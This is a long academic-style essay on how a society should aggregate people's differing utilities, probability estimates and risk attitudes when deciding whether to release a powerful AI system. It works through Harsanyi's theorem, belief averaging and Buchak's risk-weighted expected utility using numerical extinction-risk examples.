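Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that the rule of that name is the only one that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's axioms for preferences over lotteries. The main axiom they weaken is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which any rule that adds up normalised utilities violates. Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the same rule by adding conditions to Harsanyi's own, without considering what society would do if people's preferences were different.

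Giving up independence can be a serious drawback when nobody knows what AI might make possible. Suppose we add infinite consumption to the list of outcomes, although no available release would produce it. In Jones's model, infinite consumption is worth nearly ten times as much as growth-only success to the developers, but only about 2% more to the regulators and 1% more to the public. Rescaling everyone's best outcome to 1 therefore cuts the developers' influence over the original decision to about a tenth of that of either other group. The social cutoff for the same release falls from 13.9% to about 5%. If the developers had γ = 1, infinite consumption would have infinite utility for them and they would lose all their influence.

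Arrow noticed this sensitivity in 1951, according to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024). Even adding an option that is worse for everyone than another option can change the result by extending the bottom of somebody's scale. *Quantifying Inefficiency* proposes a related ranking that avoids this by setting each person's scale using only options that society couldn't improve on for everyone at once. Dhillon and Mertens instead assume that the list already includes the best and worst outcomes each person could ever face. That may work for dividing a budget, where we know the extremes, but people arguing about superintelligence disagree about whether the best outcome is 10% growth or a thousand-year life.

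Their theorem also leaves out societies where some people have identical or exactly opposite preferences, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out. That paper obtains the same rule by relaxing independence in a different way. In *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021), Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber choose a different scale, which ensures that a transfer from a rich person to a poor one always counts as an improvement. I can see the appeal of each scale, but people's choices between gambles give no reason to prefer one over another.

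### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought he had given utilitarianism a modern foundation. Sen disagreed, and the economist John Weymark developed the objection in a 1991 survey of their debate. Utilitarians want to add up how well people's lives go, but Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between lotteries and needn't measure welfare. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) quote Sen's complaint that the result "asserts a good deal less than classical utilitarianism does".

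Adding utilities is partly a matter of presentation. If we instead raise *e* to the power of each person's expected utility and multiply the results, society's ranking of lotteries stays the same. Weymark concluded that nothing in Harsanyi's assumptions makes the sum, rather than the product, the true measure of social welfare.

This doesn't prove that the utilities fail to measure welfare. Mongin and Pivato accuse some critics of concluding that they do not measure it merely because they might not, and point out that extra axioms could give the utilities the meaning Harsanyi wanted. Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a partial defence along these lines. They start with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by adding up welfare in the old utilitarian sense, and then introduce lotteries, which lets them test the connection with utilitarianism without assuming it.

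For the release decision, the objection weakens the case for equal weights more than it weakens the theorem. A society that wants to be coherent and respect unanimous preferences still has to rank lotteries as if it were adding up utilities, whatever those utilities measure. But if they don't measure welfare, giving them equal weights doesn't show equal concern for people. The public might have a low cutoff because extra wealth benefits them little or because they strongly dislike risk, and someone choosing the weights could reasonably want to know which.

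### Should society have its own attitude to risk?

Dietrich (2026) tries to separate these two explanations in *Welfare vs. Utility*. On this view, a utility function combines the welfare a person gets from each outcome with their attitude to risk in welfare.

To tell them apart, Dietrich assumes that a person's attitude to risk in welfare is constant. If an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4. Utility *U* and welfare *W* are then related by

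$$U=\frac{e^{\rho W}-1}{\rho}$$

where ρ is negative for someone who dislikes risk in welfare, and *U* = *W* when ρ is zero. Dietrich also assumes that welfare can be arbitrarily high or low. With a zero and a unit for welfare, these assumptions are enough to work out both *W* and ρ from choices between lotteries.

Applied to consumption gambles with a constant γ, Dietrich's method implies that welfare is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, whatever γ is. Developers, regulators and the public would all get the same welfare from a given income and would differ only in how much they dislike risk. This result depends heavily on the assumption that welfare has no upper limit. Someone with γ = 3 may believe that no fortune could make their life much better, but the method would treat that belief as a dislike of risk.

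If people dislike risk in welfare, adding up their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities gives extra weight to gains for those with low welfare. Harsanyi would then be a prioritarian (someone who thinks benefits matter more when they go to the worse off) without meaning to be. Dietrich also argues that treating the sum as social welfare makes society neutral to risk in that welfare, overruling its members' attitudes. "Overruling" seems too strong to me for society's choices, because if everybody had the regulators' utility function, Harsanyi's society would have the same cutoff as the regulators, 4.9%.

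Dietrich's alternative is to add up welfare, then give society the average of its members' attitudes to risk. Suppose all three groups get a welfare of 0 from extinction, 6 from the status quo and 10 from success. Their usual cutoffs then imply a risk attitude ρ of about −0.04 for developers, −0.48 for regulators and −0.65 for the public, which average −0.39. A society that maximised expected welfare would accept a 40% risk, more than any of the groups would. Applying the average attitude to average welfare gives a cutoff of 7.8%, which looks like a sensible compromise.

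But Dietrich applies the average attitude to *total* welfare. With one person in each group, the totals are 18 for the status quo and 30 for success, and the social cutoff is only 0.09%, so society would refuse a 1% risk that all three people would accept. Adding people lowers the cutoff further, because the total at stake grows while ρ stays the same. Dietrich's proposal keeps society's preferences coherent by giving up the Pareto principle, and for a risk that everyone shares, the violation can be severe. Using average welfare would remove the effect of population size.

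### When more caution makes society take more risks

Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, proved that when outcomes describe how much each person has to consume, Harsanyi's framework conflicts with the seemingly natural requirement that society become more risk averse if everybody does. If society meets this requirement and also respects unanimous preferences between lotteries, it must always adopt one person's attitude to risk. Which person that is can change only if people's rankings of outcomes that involve no risk change.

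Two societies of two people each illustrate the problem. Suppose a society can either give one person $100,000 and the other $4,000 for certain, or toss a coin that gives them either $49,000 each or $45,000 each. If both people are neutral about risk, we can add up their incomes. The certain option totals $104,000 and the coin toss averages $94,000, so the society chooses the certain option.

If both people become risk averse, so that each one's utility is the square root of their income in thousands, the certain option has a total utility of 12 and the coin toss averages about 13.7. Society switches to the gamble even though both people have become more cautious. The same curve that makes each person dislike risk also makes society dislike inequality, and here the second effect is stronger.

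Hayashi sees two options. We can accept that people's attitudes to risk affect how society judges even outcomes that involve no risk, as economists often do when they study taxation. Or we can stop treating these attitudes as a matter of taste that society must respect, in which case society would no longer have to follow people's preferences between lotteries, even when they are unanimous.

The problem doesn't arise in the simple release decision. All three groups rank success above the status quo and the status quo above extinction, and becoming more risk averse doesn't change that ranking. If we set each group's utility at 0 for extinction and 1 for success, and keep the weights fixed, the social cutoff is a weighted average of the groups' cutoffs, so it falls whenever a group becomes more cautious. Hayashi's result matters when a release also changes who is rich, for example because a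 few companies would keep most of the gains.

### People who are unsure of their own tastes

Few people know whether they would accept a 2% or a 5% risk of extinction, but Harsanyi assumes that everyone can rank every pair of lotteries. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, drop this assumption. They give each person a set of utility functions. The person considers one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set, and may reserve judgment when the functions rank the lotteries differently.

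The Pareto principle can then miss a kind of agreement. Suppose some people prefer a ban to a release and the rest can't rank the two. The preference for the ban isn't unanimous, but nobody thinks the release is at least as good. Kurata and Nakamura require that society not consider the release at least as good either.

They prove that society must then have a set of utility functions too. For any choice of one function from each person's set, society's set must contain some weighted sum of the chosen functions. The only other requirement is that everybody ranks some pair of outcomes, such as success and extinction, the same way under all of their functions. Earlier work had shown that the ordinary Pareto principle makes every function in society's set a weighted sum, but lets society discard combinations it doesn't like. The two principles together prevent this. If everyone has the same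 set of functions, society must have that set too.

For example, suppose the regulators can't decide between their own cutoff of 4.9% and the public's 1.9%. If extinction has utility 0, success has utility 1 and the groups always get equal weight, society's cutoff is anywhere from 12.9% to 13.9%. Society approves releases with risks below that range, rejects those above it and has no verdict on those inside it. If all three groups were unsure about every cutoff from 1.9% to 35%, society would have to be just as unsure, so it would have no verdict on a 10% risk.

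The weights are no more constrained than in Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, and society can even use different weights for different combinations. A government with a deadline still needs another rule for cases without a clear answer, such as keeping the status quo until the answer is clear.

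## When the groups also disagree about the probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem allows people to have different tastes and attitudes to risk, but assumes that they agree on the probability of each outcome. This is unrealistic for AI, since experts' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe run from practically zero to 99%. When people disagree about probabilities as well as tastes, a society usually can't both maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous preference.

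### Why Harsanyi's result breaks

Suppose a government has money to spend after a safety test on a new AI system. Mara wants the money to go to hospitals, and Tom wants just as strongly for it to go to schools. The government gives their preferences equal weight, so it considers the two uses equally good. Mara thinks the system has a 75% chance of passing the test, and Tom thinks it has a 25% chance.

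The government could promise to fund hospitals if the system passes and schools if it fails. Mara and Tom both prefer this to the reverse promise, because each thinks it gives them a 75% chance of getting what they want. But the government values the two promises equally, whatever probability it gives to a pass. If the promise Mara and Tom prefer costs slightly more to administer, the government will choose the other, against both their wishes. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) use an abstract version of this example in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*.

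The government could instead add up Mara's and Tom's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. This rule always follows a unanimous preference. But it gives Mara's tastes three times as much weight as Tom's if the system passes, and a third as much if it fails. The government would therefore prefer hospitals after a pass and schools after a failure, even though the test has nothing to do with either. This violates Savage's version of expected utility theory, which requires an outcome to have the same value in every state of the world.

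In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that the problem is general. They assume that a group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities. The group must also adopt any probabilities that all its members share, and must never choose an option when everyone prefers another. The only rules that meet these conditions take the group's probabilities from a single person.

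Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without assuming that society pools beliefs and tastes separately. It is enough that society and its members all satisfy Savage's axioms and that society respects the Pareto principle. The two-person case, which Mongin sets out in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, is the starkest. If two people have different probabilities, and their utility functions are neither equivalent nor exact opposites, society must copy both the probabilities and the tastes of one of them. (This person need not be a dictator in Arrow's sense, because the theorem considers one set of preferences at a time.)

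Under the stronger Pareto principle, no rule works, not even copying one person. The principle requires society to side with Tom whenever he has a preference and Mara is indifferent, but a society that copies Mara would be indifferent too.

### Two people who both want a release

Suppose Mara and Tom now have to judge whether to release a powerful system. Mara thinks the risk of extinction is 1% and would accept up to 2%. Tom thinks it is 30% and would accept up to 35%. Both therefore support releasing it.

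The government pools their beliefs and tastes separately. Tom is an expert on how AI systems fail, so his probability gets 80% of the weight. Most of the population shares Mara's tastes, so hers get 80%. If we again give extinction a utility of 0 and success a utility of 1 for each person, the pooled cutoff is the weighted average of their cutoffs:

$$\text{risk}=0.2\times1\%+0.8\times30\%=24.2\%$$

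$$\text{cutoff}=0.8\times2\%+0.2\times35\%=8.6\%$$

The government refuses a release that both of them want, although each choice of weights is easy to defend.

With equal weights, the average risk estimate is 15.5% and the average cutoff is 18.5%, so the government approves. In this simple case, using the same weights for beliefs and tastes can never overturn a unanimous decision, because if everyone's estimate is below their own cutoff, the average estimate is below the average cutoff.

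But this protection depends on the utility scale. If the scale sets the status quo at 0 and success at 1, the equal-weight cutoff falls to 3.8%, and the government refuses.

With more outcomes, equal weights can also overturn a unanimous choice on the usual scale. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* gives an example with two options, *x* and *y*, and two states of the world. Option *x* gives Alice a utility of 10 in the first state and 3 in the second, while *y* gives her 1 and 6. Bob gets 2 and 9 from *x*, and 9 and 2 from *y*.

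| | Chance of the first state | Expected utility of *x* | Expected utility of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 20% | 4.4 | **5.0** |
| Bob | 70% | 4.1 | **6.9** |
| Averaged beliefs and utilities | 45% | **6.0** | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer *y*, but *x* scores higher on the averages. Setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 before averaging doesn't change this. Metschl adapts the example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa (1968), who thought the averages gave the right answer.

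### Does their agreement deserve respect?

Raiffa's view is reasonable if people agree only because their disagreements cancel out. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In one of his examples, a poor, traditional country can have a free bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The rest want it because they expect it to make life a little more convenient without threatening the old ways. Mongin argues that their unanimity gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge, since one group's reasons contradict the other's.

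*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing. Both want to fight because each is at least 85% sure he will win. They can't both be right, and whoever wins, their utilities will add up to −4.

Mara and Tom want the same outcome and fear the same outcome, which makes them quite different from the duellists. Two proposed tests for when society should respect unanimity give different results in their case.

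In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) ask whether any single set of beliefs could justify the choice to everyone. The duel fails this test because no single probability makes both men favourites to win. The release passes because Mara and Tom would both accept a 1% risk.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, which Metschl describes. Each person keeps their own tastes but tries out everyone else's probabilities, and a preference counts only if everyone would still hold it with each set. Mara would refuse the release at Tom's 30%, so it fails the test, even though Tom would still want it at Mara's 1%.

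Levi's test seems the better one here. If Mara and Tom agreed on the risk, both would approve below 2%, they would disagree between 2% and 35%, and both would refuse above 35%. Mara therefore consents only because she thinks Tom's estimate is far too high. A government that trusts his estimate enough to give it 80% of the weight can't also rely on her consent.

Overruling people because of their beliefs can be paternalistic, though, as Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) argue in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*. In their example, a father can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever child does better in the next test. Each child expects only a one-in-three chance of doing better, so both prefer three years each. The eight-year plan provides more years of education in total whoever wins, but many people would still side with the children.

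But the children can't both be right either, since their chances of winning add up to two-thirds. We may side with them because three years each is fairer than eight for one and none for the other, rather than because they agree.

Statewise dominance is the principle that society should prefer one option to another if it considers the first option's outcome better in every possible state. By this principle, the eight-year plan is better than the three-year plan, and the duel is worse than no duel. Ceron and Vergopoulos prove that a society can fully respect both statewise dominance and the Pareto principle only if its members have essentially the same beliefs.

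Their compromise adds up the expected utilities that people calculate for themselves, then takes a weighted average of that sum and the expected utility that society calculates with its own beliefs. With 80% of the weight on Mara's tastes and society's estimate at 24.2%, the government would approve the release only if people's own calculations got at least about 90% of the weight in that average.

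### Averaging beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep expected utility for society and restrict the Pareto principle. Their condition requires society to be indifferent between two options if everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on the probability of each option's outcomes. It applies to any choice that depends on a fair coin, but not to the duel.

Harsanyi's theorem applies to these options, so society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Gilboa and colleagues prove that society's probabilities must also be weighted sums of its members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. The key step concerns an event that everyone considers 50% likely. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society must therefore be indifferent too, which means it must also consider the event 50% likely.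 The rest of the proof extends this to other events.

The weights on beliefs needn't match the weights on tastes, so the theorem allows the government's 24.2% estimate and 8.6% cutoff.

In *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) adds conditions that determine both sets of weights. The resulting rule averages people's probabilities with equal weight and combines their utilities by relative utilitarianism, which scales everyone's utilities to the same range. For Mara and Tom, the 15.5% risk is below the 18.5% cutoff, so the government approves.

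One of Brandl's main conditions concerns a person who was indifferent between all options and then forms preferences. If society was indifferent between two options and this person comes to prefer one, society should prefer it too. Like the restricted Pareto principle, this condition applies only if the person and society agree on the probabilities of the two options' outcomes. Brandl also weakens Arrow's independence condition, much as Dhillon and Mertens do.

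Equal weights come from the condition that society treats everyone alike, so an expert's forecast counts no more than anyone else's. A society of 98 people like Mara and two like Tom would put the risk at about 1.6%. If we drop the equal-treatment condition, each person can have one weight for beliefs and another for tastes. The government can then give experts' forecasts more weight, but it has to choose the weights itself.

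Averaging probabilities also has a technical flaw. The result depends on whether we average before or after taking new evidence into account, and it shouldn't. Suppose Mara and Tom both see a test result that is ten times as likely if the system is deadly as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, Mara's estimate rises from 1% to 9% and Tom's from 30% to 81%, which average 45%. But if we first average their original estimates to get 15.5%, and then update on the same evidence, we get 65%.

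Dietrich (2021) shows in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that this problem disappears if society combines probabilities by a geometric average, which multiplies them instead of adding them, while still adding up utilities. With equal weights, Mara and Tom's original estimates combine to about 6%, and the test result raises this to 40% whether society combines the estimates before or after updating on it. If Tom's estimate gets 80% of the weight, the combined figure before the test is 16.8% instead of 24.2%, still well above the 8.6% cutoff.

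Neither kind of average works if people have different evidence about the same risk. Suppose a system is deadly if and only if two independent safeguards both fail, and each has a 5% chance of failing. One evaluator inspects the first safeguard and finds that it has failed, and another finds the same for the second. Knowing only their own result, each reports a 5% risk. Any average of their estimates is 5%, but their findings together show that the system is certainly deadly. Mongin makes the same point with two people who each draw a ball from an urn, and concludes that society needn't accept even a unanimous judgment about probabilities.

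Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, point out that the restricted Pareto principle can go wrong in this way. They also argue that there is no reason to expect one theorem to settle both what a society should believe, which is a question about evidence, and how it should weigh people's interests, which is a question of ethics. They apply the Pareto principle only to choices that depend on something like the spin of a roulette wheel, where even people with very different beliefs give almost the same odds. Society must then add up utilities, but the theorem doesn't restrict what society believes about anything else.

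### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Many people can't honestly give a single probability of extinction, but could give a range, such as 1% to 10%. One way to decide with such a range is to judge each option by the probability in the range that makes it look worst.

Danan and colleagues explain that this makes it harder to combine people's preferences. Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud proved in 2008 that when people who decide in this way have different tastes, society can't always follow a preference they all share, even if they all have the same range of probabilities.

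Suppose Mara and Tom both think the chance of passing the safety test is between 25% and 75%. If the government promises hospitals after a pass and schools after a failure, the worst case for each of them is a 25% chance of getting what they want. Both would rather have the government toss a coin, which gives each of them a 50% chance. But the government considers hospitals and schools equally good, so it sees no advantage in the coin. Danan and colleagues call this spurious hedging, because the coin protects Mara against a failed test and Tom against a successful one.

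They propose that society should follow a unanimous preference only if each person would keep it under every probability in their own range. Under this rule, society must add up its members' utilities, and its range must lie within the overlap of their ranges. If Mara's range were 1% to 10% and Tom's were 5% to 40%, society's range would have to lie between 5% and 10%.

This makes society more certain than either of them, which is hard to justify unless both have good reasons for excluding the probabilities they do. It also gives too much power to overconfident people. If somebody whose tastes count at all insists the risk is exactly 7%, society must use 7%. And if the ranges don't overlap, as when Mara says 1% and Tom says 30%, society can't count the tastes of both.

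A weaker condition fixes this by requiring society to follow such robust agreement only when everyone also has the same tastes over the outcomes involved. Society's range of probabilities can then be any part of the span between the lowest and highest individual estimates, which for Mara and Tom is 1% to 30%. Society may therefore have a range even if each member gives an exact number.

With a cutoff of 8.6% and a range from 1% to 30%, the release is better than the status quo at 1% and worse at 30%. A government that considers only the worst case refuses the release. One that takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases refuses if the worst case gets more than about 26% of the weight. Danan and colleagues' conditions on beliefs don't determine that weight, so using a range replaces the disagreement about probabilities with one about how cautious to be.

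### Splitting the work between evaluators and politicians

A natural way to organise these decisions is to have technical evaluators estimate the risk and an elected body set the cutoff. Because this pools beliefs and tastes separately, it will sometimes reject an option that everybody wants. That seems acceptable when people agree only because their beliefs conflict. Appointing a single official forecaster wouldn't prevent the rejection, because Tom's 30% is also above the 8.6% cutoff.

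The split works only if evaluators report probabilities instead of recommendations. If Mara and Tom were the evaluators and each reported only that the system was safe enough to release, the government would not learn that one of them put the chance of extinction at 30%. Evaluators should also share their evidence before giving estimates, so that they don't miss a danger like the two failed safeguards.

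Politics can still influence the choice of evaluators. With a cutoff of 8.6%, the government approves the release if Tom's estimate gets less than about 26% of the weight, and refuses it otherwise. A minister who wants the release can therefore get it by appointing enough evaluators whose estimates are close to Mara's. Setting the weights in advance according to forecasting records would make this harder, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

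If the evaluators give a range, somebody also has to decide how cautious to be about it. Pivato and Tchouante treat this as a separate question of prudence, which neither evidence nor ethics settles. Evaluators who report only the top of their range, to be safe, make this decision for the politicians. The politicians may then lower the cutoff for the same reason and count the same caution twice.

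Evaluators' estimates are also hard to check against their behaviour. A ticket that pays a million dollars if humanity goes extinct is worthless to everybody, so we couldn't use its price to infer anyone's estimate of the risk. Under expected utility theory, we can infer probabilities from choices only if the value of a prize doesn't depend on which state occurs, and Mongin notes that whether a person lives or dies is the standard exception.

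He shows that society can respect every unanimous preference if we let values depend on the state, as with the government that preferred hospitals after a pass and schools after a failure. But the same choices then fit many different probabilities, so nobody can use them to tell what people believe from what they want. Evaluators therefore have to state their probabilities and publish the evidence behind them, so that others can challenge the reasoning.

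## Attitudes to risk that expected utility does not allow

Even if everyone accepted the evaluators' probabilities, some people would want a 5% chance of extinction to count for more than 5%. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because it weights every outcome by exactly its probability. The best-known theory that allows it is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Its three components are utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk (Buchak 2017, *Precis of Risk and Rationality*).

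### How the weighting works

For an option with two possible outcomes, Buchak starts with the utility of the worse one and adds part of the difference between the two:

$$\text{value}=u(\text{worse})+r(p)\times[u(\text{better})-u(\text{worse})]$$

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and the risk function *r* turns that probability into a weight. The weight is 0 for an impossible outcome and 1 for a certain one, and it never falls as the probability rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 95% chance of success counts as 0.95², or about 90%, so a 5% risk of failure counts as about 10%. A bold person might have *r*(*p*) = √*p*, so that the same 95% chance counts as about 97%.

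Buchak ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best. She then weights the gain in utility from each outcome to the next by applying *r* to the probability of doing at least that well.

In the three-group example, the regulators' status quo has a utility of 0.951 on a scale where extinction is 0 and success is 1. A regulator with these utilities and *r*(*p*) = *p*² would approve a release with risk δ only if (1 − δ)² is more than 0.951, which lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 2.5%. Using the same *r* for the other groups lowers the developers' cutoff from 35% to 19% and the public's from 1.9% to just under 1%.

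The theory also makes sense of Kate's decision to book the dull restaurant although she valued the fashionable one more than twice as highly. If her risk function is *p*², a 50% chance of a table counts as 25%, so she will book the dull restaurant unless the fashionable one is more than four times as good.

### The case for the theory and the orthodox reply

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. If her utility is just her pleasure, expected utility theory requires her to take the gamble, because its expected 50 species are more than the certain 49. Choosing the 49 seems sensible, though, and she needs only a little caution to do it, such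 as *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.04.

A defender of expected utility can reply, as with Kate, that Sheila's choice reveals her utilities. But this reply can't explain the choices that Allais found, because no utility function fits them.

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, uses a version of the Allais paradox with larger prizes. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Buchak's theory fits both choices if, for example, a person's utility is the square root of their winnings in millions and *r*(*p*) = *p*². The certain million is then worth 1 and the first gamble 0.992, while the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.022 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.012.

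A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists the possible responses: reject expected utility theory, call the choices irrational, or describe the outcomes differently. Raiffa suggested the last. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million brings regret, so it is worse than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. This is a plausible account of how people feel, but if we can always add another feeling to an outcome, expected utility theory will fit any choice and can no longer guide decisions.

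Small bets provide another argument for Buchak's theory. Matthew Rabin showed that if someone refused an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were, and did so only because their utility function was curved, they would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes Rabin's theorem as strong evidence that this curvature can't fully explain plausible levels of caution.

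Buchak's theory has odd consequences of its own. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a certain utility of 0.25 is as good as an even chance of 1 or 0. Yet a coin toss to decide between the two is worth only 0.19, so a person would give something up to avoid it. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) argues that a rational person should be indifferent to such a coin toss, and that neither Buchak's theory nor expected utility handles risk adequately.

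According to Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak agrees that maximising expected utility is rational but denies that rationality requires it. Even if Buchak is wrong, society still has to deal with attitudes to risk that expected utility does not allow, because many of its members will have them.

### Blessenohl's dilemma

In 2020 the philosopher Simon Blessenohl argued that differences in risk attitude can leave society with two bad options. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (Cibinel 2022) describes these as choosing something that everyone likes less or something that is sure to turn out worse.

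For example, suppose society must choose between two acts whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. The numbers measure Ann's and Bob's welfare on a common scale. Ann is cautious, with *r*(*p*) = *p*², and Bob is bold, with *r*(*p*) = √*p*.

| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann under act A | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| Ann under act B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Bob under act A | 10 | 0 | **7.07** |
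| Bob under act B | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Ann and Bob both prefer A, which gives the gamble to the person who likes gambling. But if the coin lands heads, A leaves one person with 10 and the other with 5, while B leaves one with 10.1 and the other with 5.1. If it lands tails, A leaves them with 5 and 0, and B with 5.1 and 0.1. Either way, the better-off person and the worse-off person each have 0.1 more under B than under A. If it doesn't matter who is in which position, B is sure to turn out better, so society must either overrule both people or choose the act that is sure to be worse.

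The conflict disappears if Ann and Bob maximise their expected welfare. Each then values A at 5 and B at 5.1, so both prefer B. The conflict cannot arise for any number of people, because an act that is sure to produce a higher total also has a higher expected total. The expected total is the sum of everyone's expected welfare, so at least one person must expect to do better under that act.

The conflict returns even if only one person departs from maximising expected welfare. In Pettigrew's version, Ann maximises expected welfare and Bob is mildly cautious, with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.4. The first act gives Ann an even chance of 12 or −8 and gives Bob 0. The second gives Bob the same gamble and gives Ann 1. Ann values the gamble at 2, so she prefers it to 1. Bob values it at −0.42, so he prefers 0. Both therefore prefer the first act, although the second produces one more unit of total welfare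 however the gamble turns out.

The same dilemma can arise even when people satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If Ann's utility is the square root of her welfare and Bob's is the square of his, both still prefer A. The dilemma arises because they care about risk in welfare itself, whether we represent that attitude with a curved utility function or a risk function.

Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities favors A in this case, as long as both weights are positive. The contradiction does not arise, because under this method B's outcomes are not always better. For example, with equal weights on the two utilities, society prefers A's result after heads, because Bob's utility rises so steeply at high levels of welfare.

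### When risk attitudes affect choices without risk

Harsanyi's solution has the awkward consequence that attitudes to risk can affect how welfare should be divided even when there is no risk. Suppose Ann and Bob have these utility functions, and society has ten units of welfare to divide between them. If we set each person's utility at 0 for no welfare and 1 for ten units, total utility is highest when Bob gets about 9.3 units and Ann gets about 0.7. Bob gets nearly everything because he likes gambling.

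Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber see a puzzle about how to measure well-being. Society should choose rationally and respect people's preferences about risk, but it also seems that attitudes to risk should not affect how we judge a situation without risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that these principles conflict, much as Hayashi's requirements do.

In 2020, Ittay Nissan-Rozen proved a result closer to Blessenohl's. Cibinel (2024) explains in *Welfare and autonomy under risk* that both results show the conflict affects even a society that judges outcomes simply by adding up welfare. One reply to Nissan-Rozen is that a person's welfare depends partly on the chances they had. On this view, Ann is worse off with 0.1 after a gamble she dreaded than she would be with 0.1 for certain, so B isn't sure to be better.

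The view that chances are part of welfare seems wrong for at least some kinds of welfare. Cibinel asks us to imagine caring only about the welfare of a person in pain. We should hope that they are in less pain, and it shouldn't matter to us whether they like taking risks. But if chances are part of welfare, a large enough taste for risk could make up for some extra pain. A person may well suffer from fear before a gamble, but we can count that fear as ordinary suffering without making risk attitudes part of welfare.

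Ann and Bob disagree about risk, but Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that the conflict can arise between people with exactly the same attitude. Mogensen adapts the example to two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both make Allais's choices. A lottery with 100 tickets determines what each receives, in millions of dollars:

| Tickets | Gamble E: Afryea, Beom-seok | Gamble F: Afryea, Beom-seok |
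|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 90–99 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| 100 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Gamble F gives Afryea a certain million and Beom-seok a 10% chance of five million, so each gets the gamble they prefer. Whichever ticket is drawn, however, E and F hand out the same two sums and differ only in who gets which. If we improve E slightly for everyone, both people will still prefer F, but E is certain to turn out better. No theory of how to pool different risk attitudes can solve this problem, because Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude to risk.

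An earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2022), has a simpler case. Two people can have 5 units of welfare each for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have *r*(*p*) = *p*², so each values the coin toss at only 2.75, although it raises total welfare from 10 to 11. Someone who dislikes inequality could deny that 11 and 0 is a better outcome than 5 and 5. That objection doesn't work for the lottery, where both gambles produce the same inequality.

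### Which premise to give up

Pettigrew gives up the requirement to follow unanimous preferences. He points out that B is the right choice under any plausible theory on which society should aim for the greatest total welfare, including the theory that it should maximise expected total welfare. So Buchak's approach isn't the only one that violates the requirement.

That answers the charge that Buchak's theory is uniquely bad, but it doesn't explain why society should ignore Ann and Bob. Mara and Tom wanted the same release for contradictory reasons, whereas Ann and Bob agree on all the probabilities, so their unanimity is much harder to dismiss as a mistake. Mogensen adds that a society can't consult people's risk attitudes out of respect for them and then choose gamble E, which both people reject. Afryea and Beom-seok could complain that any risk function would have permitted E, so the choice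 took no account of theirs.

A society with its own cautious attitude can overrule people in even stranger cases. In one of Nebel's examples, it has to choose between two policies whose results depend on which of two equally likely events occurs:

| | First event: Cat, Dan | Second event: Cat, Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Policy C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 |
| Policy D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 |

Cat and Dan each have at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of welfare under D as under C, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Both should therefore prefer D, whatever their attitudes to risk. But if society gives the worse-off person three times as much weight as the better-off person, and the worse event three times as much weight as the better event, C scores 32 and D scores 31.5. Choosing C protects society against a bad social outcome but gives everybody worse prospects.

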